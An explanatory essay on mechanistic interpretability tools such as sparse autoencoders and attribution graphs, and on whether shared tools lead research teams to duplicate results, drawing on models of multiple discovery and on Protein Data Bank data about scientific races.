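# Shared tools and duplicated results in mechanistic interpretability, 2023 to 2026

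## The tools, the question and the terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Language models such as Claude and GPT-4 acquire their abilities in training rather than from a programmer's design, so no specification explains how a model arrived at a given answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, describes much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

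Between 2023 and 2026, many teams came to use the same few methods (sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs) to break networks into parts, often with the same public software. Sharing tools saves labour, but it may also lead several teams to the same finding at the same time. In that case, any one of them could have worked on something else with little loss to the field. No one appears to have published a census of duplicated work in the field, so it is hard to tell whether this has happened.

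### Features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations move in that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a well-known example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

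Features often don't have a neuron of their own, so interpreting a model takes more than labelling its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and researchers can infer little about which feature is present from knowing that one of them is active.

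The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions, where there are too few neurons for each colour to have its own. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes its neighbours appear faintly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

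Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest possible case. Two features share one number, which is +1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. A network that stored only one feature would be wrong about the other a hundred times as often. The decoder has to be nonlinear; the best linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

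Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but stored extra ones when the features were sparse, using directions that were not all at right angles.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and don't interfere. When Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, the neurons stayed polysemantic because a network can lower its prediction error by letting one neuron represent several things ambiguously. Partly for this reason,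 they left the network as it was and looked for its features after training.

### Three tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations in order to undo the overlap. Its encoder takes the activations x and assigns a strength to each entry in a large dictionary of features, with most strengths at zero. Its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are

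f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

where the W's are learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Up to scaling, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many features, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. (Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways.)

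A small worked example, adapted from a geometry in Shi and colleagues, has two neurons and three features. The feature directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with zero offsets and λ = 0.1. An input that contains only the first feature, at strength 2, produces the activations (2, 0). The encoder scores the three directions at 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). Reconstruction is exact, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), the scores after ReLU are 1, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87). The SAE has picked the right two features but at half their true strength, and the loss rises to 1.2. If all three features are equally present, the activations cancel to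 (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can separate the two cases.

Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on eight billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. The example also started from the true directions, which nobody has for a real model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, stress that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is not the same as recovering the features a model really has. Sharkey and colleagues add that the dictionary depends on the data used to train it. Two teams that train SAEs on the same model can therefore get different lists of features, which complicates any claim that they found the same thing.

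Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in a text and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process it at each position. A transcoder has almost the same design as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding a set of activations, it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore replace the reconstruction term of the loss with ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and keep the sparsity penalty. Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. To follow an SAE feature through an MLP, a researcher may have to account for an unmanageable number of neurons, and the result holds only for the input being studied. The direct effect of a transcoder feature on one in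 a later layer, at the same position in the text, is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number that depends only on the trained weights. If that number is 0.5 and the earlier feature has activation 3, it contributes 1.5 to the later one. On an input where the earlier feature is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the number is still 0.5. Transcoder features also seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

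An attribution graph combines many such effects in one diagram, showing how features influenced one another and the output on one input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoder features. In their variant, a feature can contribute to all later layers as well as its own. For a chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed so that the features' effects on one another add up. The nodes are active features, pieces of the prompt, candidate outputs and the transcoder's errors, and each arrow is labelled with the size of a direct effect. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm then prunes the graph, typically reducing the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by a fifth, and researchers label what remains and group similar features by hand.

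One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the first letters of those words, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Such a graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, only the last digit of the answer changed, from 95 to 98.

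These graphs are incomplete. The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word or word-piece as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, from which the researchers had excluded the easy ones. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but the two models may still compute them differently. The original method also didn't explain why attention moves information where it does. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aimed to explain this. By then outsiders could make their own graphs with a free library for popular open models and an interactive viewer, which Anthropic had announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

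### Words for duplicated work

Suppose a team in Lisbon starts work in March on a small open model and finds a feature that is active as long as a quotation remains open. It publishes on 10 June. A team in Osaka starts in April on the same model, finds the same feature, and has a draft ready on 20 June without having heard of Lisbon's result. This is a *parallel result*, in which two or more teams reach the same main finding or method, each without knowing of the other's result while doing the work. For the Osaka team it is also *scooping*, whether the team publishes second or abandons the draft. An abandoned draft leaves no trace in the literature, so a count based on published papers will miss it.

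If Osaka instead starts in September, still unaware of the Lisbon paper (perhaps because it appeared in a linguistics journal and used other terms), and finds the same feature, that is *rediscovery*, which means reaching a result that was already in print but unknown to the team. The starting date also decides cases in between. If Osaka's work was well under way when Lisbon published, the result is parallel even if Osaka finished some weeks later.

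If the Osaka team still starts in September but reads the paper first, it may repeat the experiment to see whether the finding holds, which is a *replication*. It may instead accept the finding and ask whether the same feature also tracks quoted strings in computer code. This is *follow-on work*, which duplicates nothing, even if the two papers have similar titles. One publication can contain both. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describe their joint project as "replications and extensions" of the earlier work on such graphs. These organisations were working together and from a known source, although similar graphs from all five would look like heavy duplication to someone who saw only the results.

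Deciding whether two results are the same is harder than dating them. Suppose Osaka had worked at the same time as Lisbon, without knowing of its work, but on a different model. Their results would be two findings if the claim is that a particular model has a quotation feature, but one finding with two pieces of evidence if the claim is that language models in general have one. No formula decides this, and the tools add to the ambiguity because dictionaries vary with the training data and people write the labels. Sharkey and colleagues also concede that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. A count of parallel results therefore depends on the rule for sameness, and a generous rule will give a much higher count than a strict one.

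### Kuhn's stages

Discussions of shared methods in science tend to borrow from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962. In his account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a young science goes through a pre-paradigm period in which rival schools disagree about procedures and even fundamentals. Then one school solves a shared problem so impressively that followers of the other schools join it. In the period of normal science that follows, researchers take the framework for granted and use familiar methods to solve puzzles within it, reasonably expecting to succeed. At first they ignore or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the framework and the field enters a crisis, which may end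 in a shift to a new one.

Kuhn used "paradigm" in two senses. The narrow sense is a model achievement that later work imitates, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The broad sense, used below, is the set of shared concepts, methods and standards that define legitimate work in a field. *Consolidation* means only that a field's projects are moving towards a small set of common methods, software and models. Researchers can all download the same SAEs and still disagree about what would count as an explanation, so evidence of consolidation does not by itself show that mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm.

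### The claim in three links

The worry about shared tools consists of three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false. The first is that methods in mechanistic interpretability converged. The second is that this convergence raised the *duplication rate*, the share of projects that have a parallel result. The third is that a higher duplication rate lowered the *counterfactual value* of individual contributions, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if a given team had not done the work.

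Evidence of convergence would have to show that a larger fraction of projects came to use the same methods, the same software and the same few models, and that a smaller fraction used the alternatives. A growing number of SAE papers would not be enough, because one would expect that in any growing field.

The claim about duplication needs much more evidence, because the number of parallel results can rise while the rate falls. Suppose a field has 50 projects in one year, 5 of which have a parallel result, and 500 projects some years later, 30 of which do. There are now six times as many duplicates, so researchers will have more stories to tell about them, but the rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 6. Anecdotes can't reveal this fall because they don't include the total number of projects. Published counts of studies help with the total but don't show how many studies were duplicated. Lamsiyah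 and colleagues survey 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, which is a useful start. To calculate a rate, someone would also have to check whether another team had independently reached each study's main finding, and find the projects that teams abandoned after being beaten to publication.

Even if the rate of duplicated results rose, shared tools might not be the cause. The rate could also rise because more researchers were working on each open question, or appear to rise because better search engines made existing duplicates easier to notice. The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing parts of the field that adopted common tools with parts that did not, over the same years and using the same definition of a duplicate.

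Judging the value of a piece of work requires evidence of what would have happened without it, and the existence of a duplicate is only part of that evidence. If the Lisbon team had done something else, the field would have had the quotation feature ten days later, provided that Osaka's draft was sound and Osaka published it. If Osaka had been two years behind, Lisbon's work would have given the field the feature two years earlier. The evidence should therefore also cover how far apart the teams were, how much anyone did with the result in the meantime, and what the second team added, such as a check with a different dictionary or on a different model.

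## Why shared methods might raise or lower duplication in theory

The Lisbon and Osaka example included a second team by assumption. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have studied when to expect a second team to work on the same problem, mostly in older sciences or commercial research. Some of their arguments suggest that shared tools would lead teams to the same problem, while others suggest that researchers have reasons to choose different ones.

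### Why discoveries come in multiples

The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery that only one person makes a singleton, and one that several people make independently a multiple, whether it is a parallel result or a rediscovery. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he held that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation, because "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. A discovery that recurs like this can't have depended on one exceptional mind, so Merton explained it by the growth of knowledge and the intellectual climate of the time.

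Merton thought most singletons would have become multiples if other teams had not given up after the first publication scooped them. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton supported this with scientists' concern for priority, which suggests that they expect someone else to be close behind. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because any singleton can be counted as a multiple that would have happened.

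Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a way to calculate how common multiples should be in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of hands on an apple then closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent chances of it and each is small. If there are μ hands per apple on average, the probability that exactly m hands reach a given apple is

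P(m) = e^(−μ) μ^m / m!

With μ = 1, or an average of one person reaching for each apple, about 368 of the 1,000 apples are reached by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 80 by three or more. Of the 632 apples that anyone reaches, 42 per cent are multiples, meaning that more than one person reaches them. Doubling the number of people would raise that share to 69 per cent, and doubling the number of apples as well would bring it back to 42 per cent, because the share depends on the ratio of people to apples. The model also fits badly with the idea that discoveries are inevitable, since more than a third of the apples go unpicked even when there are as many people as apples.

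In 1978, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined how well the Poisson distribution fits data on multiple discoveries. He spent a decade assembling 1,434 of them, compared with Merton's 264. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, find that both collections have a longer tail than a Poisson distribution. One possible reason is that some discoveries are easier to make than others.

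In a 1959 paper on energy conservation, Thomas Kuhn asked why a number of scientists had arrived at the idea more or less independently between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s (Bowler and Morus, 2020). He pointed to a concern with engines, a philosophy of nature in which people looked for unity among natural forces, and the availability of conversion processes. In these laboratory effects, one kind of power produced another, as when a chemical reaction in a battery drives a current, or a current moves a magnet. Of the three factors, conversion processes come closest to a shared toolkit. Once many laboratories could produce these effects, many people were in a position to notice the same connection between them.

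*Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, calls Kuhn's paper "as flawed as it was insightful", expands his 12 pioneers to 20, and arrives at an appreciably different set of triggers, some of them individual. In the 1970s, Yehuda Elkana questioned whether this was a true simultaneous discovery and pointed out that people at the time confused "force" and "energy". The case also can't show how many other discoveries from the same decades, made with the same batteries and magnets, had only one discoverer, because Kuhn chose it for having several.

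### How the pursuit of credit spreads people out

Unlike Price's blindfolded pickers, scientists look around before they choose what to work on. Many of them want credit, which goes mainly to whoever is first. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether the desire for credit could lead a community to divide its work sensibly. He imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which is the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community fails whenever only models would have worked.

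Now suppose that there is a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of the prize is the probability that the method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. A crowded method therefore becomes less attractive. In one version, Kitcher sets the probability that a method succeeds with n workers at

c(1 − e^(−kn))

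where c is the highest probability the method can reach and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. For simplicity, he also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed.

Chemists who each seek the prize can come close to the best division of labour. In an illustrative case, there are ten chemists, k = 0.5, and the ceilings are 0.5 for crystallography and 0.4 for models. If all ten choose crystallography, the community has a 50 per cent chance of finding the structure. An even split is best, at 83 per cent. Prize-seekers settle at six crystallographers and four model-builders, which gives 82 per cent. They stay there because switching would lower each crystallographer's chance of the prize from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent, and would lower each model-builder's chance as well.

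Under the priority rule, science rewards the first discoverer at the expense of everyone else, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way to distribute resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Both accounts make demanding assumptions about scientists. Kitcher assumes that his prize-seekers know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed, and he defends this as an idealization. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and a co-author argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions qualitatively changes how Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave. Kitcher also found that a large community can get stuck on one method if the alternative needs a critical mass, because one scientist who switches alone achieves too little.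 His solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

A common toolkit could also weaken the incentive to spread out across methods. In the example above, suppose crystallography has excellent public software and models have none, so the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.05. All ten prize-seekers now choose crystallography, and none would gain by switching. Even the earlier split between methods wouldn't have prevented duplicated results, since all ten chemists were after the same structure. People have to choose different problems to avoid duplicating results.

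### Racing towards the attractive problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study how researchers choose between problems. In their simplest case, two researchers can work on either of two problems, one more valuable than the other. Suppose the values are 3 and 2, each researcher alone has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, and two who work independently on the same problem have a 75 per cent chance between them. If they split up, the expected value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. If both take the better problem, it is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so they should split up. But each expects 1.125 from sharing the better problem and only 1 from taking the other alone, so both work on the better problem.

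In general, let one researcher succeed with probability p and two on the same problem with probability q, and call the values z_H and z_L. Putting both researchers on the better problem maximises the total when

(q − p) z_H ≥ p z_L

but competitors both choose it whenever

½ q z_H ≥ p z_L.

The competitors' condition is easier to meet as long as the second researcher adds less than the first did. This is because part of a newcomer's expected gain comes from lowering the other researcher's chance of winning, and the newcomer has no reason to count that as a loss.

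Racing for the better problem compares less well with splitting up when researchers have more time. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance that it gets solved. Over one period, splitting up and racing both have an expected value of 1.5. Over two periods, splitting up yields 2.55 and racing 2.5, because splitting up more often leaves the better problem open for both researchers to work on next. The competitors still race, because a researcher who steps aside has to share the later benefit with the other. As a result, good problems are solved too soon and mediocre ones too late.

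Hopenhayn and Squintani's argument applies to shared tools because they call a line of research "hot" when it offers a high expected return per researcher, which includes problems that are merely easy or cheap. Bryan and Lemus, whose abstract the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, likewise find that competing firms race towards easy projects. A public set of trained SAEs makes some questions about a model much easier to answer without making any of them more important. By this reasoning, teams would crowd into those questions even if everyone would prefer them to spread out.

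This is consistent with Kitcher, because people in both models join whatever offers the best payoff after sharing. Kitcher's prize-seekers do well compared with chemists who ignore one another and all choose the same method, which is the comparison he mostly makes. Compared with the best possible division, too many of them can also choose the favourite method, as in the example where six chose it and five would have been better.

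The loss from crowding depends heavily on the assumptions. In one version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where researchers never move on to a second problem, the best allocation is worth at most about 20 per cent more than the competitive one. They argue that the losses can be far larger when researchers do move on. In the model, researchers also receive the full social value of what they find, either by winning it outright or by sharing it equally. Credit in science is not divided so neatly, so the model is a safer guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

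### Counting overlapping projects

None of these models gives a duplication rate for a field with many teams and many problems, but a simple count can. The example below uses invented numbers and is not a published result or an estimate for mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose each of n teams starts a new project as soon as it finishes the last, and every project takes the same time. The teams start on unrelated dates, know nothing about one another, and choose problems independently. A share pᵢ of all projects is on problem i.

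Consider one project that runs for a year. When it begins, each rival team is in the middle of something. During the year that team finishes and starts something else. So each rival has two projects that overlap with this one, and n − 1 rivals have 2(n − 1). The probability that any two projects concern the same problem is the probability that both concern problem 1, plus the probability that both concern problem 2, and so on, which comes to Σ pᵢ². The expected number of overlapping rival projects on the same problem is therefore

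E = 2(n − 1) Σ pᵢ².

Project length doesn't appear in the formula. If tools cut every project from a year to six months, rivals would have half as long to duplicate each project but would start projects twice as often, so duplication per project would stay the same. The field would still produce about twice as many duplicates each year, because it would complete twice as many projects.

Shared tools that shorten projects leave the average number of overlapping projects unchanged only if they speed up every team by the same factor. If a team's project lasts L and a rival's projects each last T, the team's project overlaps with an average of 1 + L/T of the rival's. When both take equally long, that average is two, but a team that takes twelve months while its rivals take three overlaps with five projects from each rival. Tools that only some teams adopt could therefore leave the slower teams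 much more exposed to duplication.

When all problems are equally attractive, Σ pᵢ² is 1 divided by the number of problems. The table gives three such cases and a fourth in which half of all projects go to ten problems.

| Teams | Problems | Spread of projects | Expected overlapping rivals per project | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Even | 0.19 | 17% |
| 100 | 200 | Even | 0.99 | 63% |
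| 100 | 1,000 | Even | 0.198 | 18% |
| 20 | 200 | Half on ten problems | 1.00 | 48% |

The first line can be checked by hand. With 20 teams, a project overlaps with 2 × 19 = 38 rival projects. Each has a 1 in 200 chance of being on the same problem, so the expected number on that problem is 38/200 = 0.19. The chance that all 38 are on other problems is 0.995³⁸, or 83 per cent, so the chance that at least one is on the same problem is 17 per cent.

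### Growth and concentration

Two changes can raise the result. *Growth* means more teams work on the same problems, as in the second line of the table. *Concentration* means the same number of teams work on fewer problems, as in the fourth. Either change brings the expected number of rivals to about 1. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model holds the number of researchers fixed, so it covers only concentration. Doubling the number of Price's pickers is an example of growth alone.

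Growth and concentration would produce different patterns of duplication. Growth raises the risk for every project, including those that use no shared tool. In the fourth case, a project on one of the ten popular problems has an 86 per cent chance of a rival, but a project elsewhere has only a 10 per cent chance, which is lower than before the crowding began. Concentration also puts several rivals on the same few problems, so the share of projects with at least one rival is 48 per cent in the fourth case and 63 per cent in the second, although the expected number of rivals per project is almost the same. A field with a few well-known cases of five projects reaching the same result may therefore have a lower duplication rate than a field with many unnoticed pairs.

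Shared tools could increase both the number of teams and their concentration on the same problems. Free software lets small groups attempt work that once required a large laboratory. It can also make the same next step obvious to everyone, much as conversion processes did in Kuhn's account. When a new kind of sparse autoencoder appears, anyone who knows the older kind can think of trying it on another model or comparing the two. But growth is harder to attribute to tools than concentration is, because people may have entered the field when language models became important and would have done so whatever software was available.

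New tools also give researchers new problems to study. Nobody could ask how transcoder features interact before transcoders existed, and each newly released model raises new questions. In the third line of the table, having five times as many problems almost exactly offsets having five times as many teams. The offset depends on teams working on the new problems, because 800 extra problems that no team chooses would leave every pᵢ unchanged.

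Researchers who use the same software may also hear sooner what others are doing, and can then choose something else. But only news of work in progress prevents parallel results. Announcing a finished result stops later teams from rediscovering it, but comes too late for a rival who is already halfway through. If teams learned of half of all clashes in advance and avoided them, the expected number of rivals would halve.

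More communication could also lead researchers to choose similar topics. Mandler (2011) models scientists who choose the projects with the highest expected value, and finds that they can favour slight variations on existing work over new lines that would eventually produce more. In his model, less communication can reduce this bias, and so can secretive scientists who like risk. News of other teams' work may therefore help two teams avoid the same experiment while leading both to work on similar topics. Theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

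### Where the count would mislead

The formula assumes that teams never deliberately avoid one another. Some surely do, because they have heard of a rival or guess that an obvious problem will attract several teams. When they do, the formula overstates the number of clashes. But teams can guess wrong and all avoid the obvious problem, leaving it unsolved, or all work on it because each expects the others to stay away.

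Overlapping projects don't always produce duplicated results. If half of all projects succeed, independently of one another, only a quarter of overlapping pairs produce two results. In other pairs, a team gives up, perhaps because its rival published first. Failures can be duplicated too. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) points out that firms benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction, so they have a reason to conceal dead ends, which the competitors then explore again. Academic teams may conceal failures for the same reason or may just not publish them. Either way, other teams can repeat the failed work, and a census of parallel results would miss it.

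The hardest assumption to defend is that a field has a definite list of problems. "Does this model have a feature for open quotations?" and "How does this model keep track of punctuation?" are partly the same question, and two teams could each answer one of them with the same experiment. Defining problems more broadly raises the count of duplicates, as does a looser rule for what counts as the same result. If every four neighbouring problems in the table's example are treated as one, the 20 teams choose among 50 equally attractive problems instead of 200. The chance that a project has an overlapping rival then rises from 17 to 54 per cent, although no team has done anything differently.

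## What studies of other sciences found about races and shared resources

Few fields record which teams are working on the same problem at the same time, which is why the examples in the previous section used invented numbers. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, does keep such records. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used them to find teams that had independently solved the same structure and see what happened to those that came second.

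### Races in the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have long been able to read the sequence of amino acids, but working out how the chain folds can take months or years. Most who do this grow the protein into a crystal, expose it to X-rays and infer the structure from the pattern. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures, because journals require this before publishing the paper.

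A deposit stays confidential until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. The archive therefore also contains finished projects that were never published.

Hill and Stein count a race when two teams have both deposited structures of the same protein before either structure is released. The team whose structure is released second can't have copied the first, and it would probably have been first if its rival had not existed. Two proteins count as the same if their amino-acid sequences are at least 50 per cent similar, a rule that a computer can apply.

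In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were studying how the same two proteins fit together. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out in June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's in August with a paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team learned of the rival paper while its own was under review, and added a statement to its paper that the two arrangements were essentially identical. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

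Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races. They involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or about 5 per cent. Only 5.6 per cent of the races had three or more competitors. The 5 per cent figure is a real duplication rate because both the duplicates and the total number of projects were counted, but it covers only teams that overlapped in the last months before publication.

The full rate must be higher. Hill and Stein wanted to compare winners with losers, so they left out near-ties, including pairs that a journal had published side by side, although these are some of the clearest parallel results. They also found many teams that were scooped earlier, after collecting X-ray data but before depositing a structure. Most deposits give the date of data collection, so they could tell which teams were already working when a rival's structure came out. Among races with the necessary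 dates, 1,778 teams were scooped at this earlier stage, compared with 979 scooped after depositing. Counting both stages gives nearly three times as many scooped teams as counting only the later one. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear at either stage.

Even so, the late-stage figure of 5 per cent is low for a field with such uniform methods. Structural biologists solve 91 per cent of proteins with X-ray crystallography and put the results in one archive, so the field is more consolidated than mechanistic interpretability is likely ever to be. They also have many problems to choose from, since the archive contains about 30,000 groups of similar proteins. A shared method doesn't lead to much duplication if people apply it to different things. But the figure is an average over 19 years, so it can't show whether duplication rose or fell as the methods improved.

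### What the losing team loses

Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners over five years. The winners averaged 28.8, so the losers would have averaged about 22.8, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. In many economic models of races, the loser gets nothing. Winning projects were published 88 per cent of the time and scooped projects only 2.6 percentage points less often, but scooped projects were a fifth less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals.

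The journal each paper appeared in accounts for most of the difference in citations. Among pairs where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the gap was 16 per cent, and it fell to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein adjusted for journal. Papers that came out within a month of each other had about the same number of citations, while those that came out eight months after the winner had about half as many. Some of this difference may arise because a team can decide to take longer once it has lost.

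Measured differences between the teams explained little of the winners' advantage in citations. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university, but adjusting for this and many other characteristics hardly changed the estimates. Reputation did affect each team's share of the pair's citations. When a well-known laboratory beat a lesser-known one, it received 65 per cent of them. When the lesser-known laboratory won, it received only 46 per cent.

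Losing also had some effect on careers. Scooped scientists were about 6 per cent less likely to be depositing structures five years later, and their later work received 20 per cent fewer citations. The fall in citations was 34 per cent for scientists early in their careers.

Teams that lost a race before depositing their structure often changed their projects. They took 1.4 years longer to get from data to publication than teams that lost after depositing. They put more structures in each paper, and their titles mentioned structure less often and function, mechanism or analysis more often. They also made more use of a technique that takes a known structure as a template for a similar one, which the rival's release had made possible. Many parallel projects therefore became more like follow-on work, and their published papers alone would not show that two teams with different findings had spent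 months working towards the same one.

### How often scientists expect to be scooped

In 2019, Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists, of whom 822 replied. They asked respondents to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop it before publication. The average answer was 27 per cent. In the archive, the figure was 3 per cent. (This is lower than the 5 per cent above because it leaves out the winners.)

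Promising projects attract more rivals, so the comparison is a little unfair. Hill and Stein therefore repeated it with races in which at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team learned early that it had been scooped. The risk in this group was 8 per cent, less than a third of what the respondents expected. The respondents also overestimated the harm of being scooped. They expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of publishing a scooped project at 67 per cent, but 85 per cent of these projects were published.

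Part of the difference may come from the definition. Hill and Stein acknowledge that a biologist might feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with a project in some other way, such as by explaining what the protein does. The low response rate could also matter, if people who had lost a race were more willing to answer. But even if both had a large effect, there is still reason to doubt that researchers can estimate a duplication rate from their own impressions.

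Even when the risk to each project is low, being scooped can be a common experience over a career. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom in which nearly two-thirds of scientists reported being scooped at least once in their careers. A third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped in their current work. If each project has an independent 3 per cent chance of being scooped, a scientist who completes 35 projects has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.97³⁵) of being scooped at least once. Hagstrom's two-thirds figure is therefore compatible with a per-project rate as low as the archive's.

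### Popular problems and hurried work

*Race to the Bottom* examines which projects attract races and how competition affects their quality. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists can see in advance how important a project is likely to be, and more of them try to enter the important ones. Once they start, they choose between working longer, which improves the result, and publishing sooner, which lowers the risk of someone else publishing first. The most important projects should therefore be the most crowded and the most hurried.

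To test this, they predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive from facts known before anyone solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 per cent. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. They measured quality by technical criteria such as the resolution of the X-ray data, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

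This fits the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani's model predicts, and it shows why an average rate can mislead. But important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of the results without any racing. Hill and Stein controlled for complexity and found little change. They also looked at publicly funded groups that were assigned to solve a wide variety of structures and cared less about publishing first. Only about a fifth of these groups' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of other structures. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of these groups' work should have dropped as much on promising proteins as other groups' did, but it dropped less.

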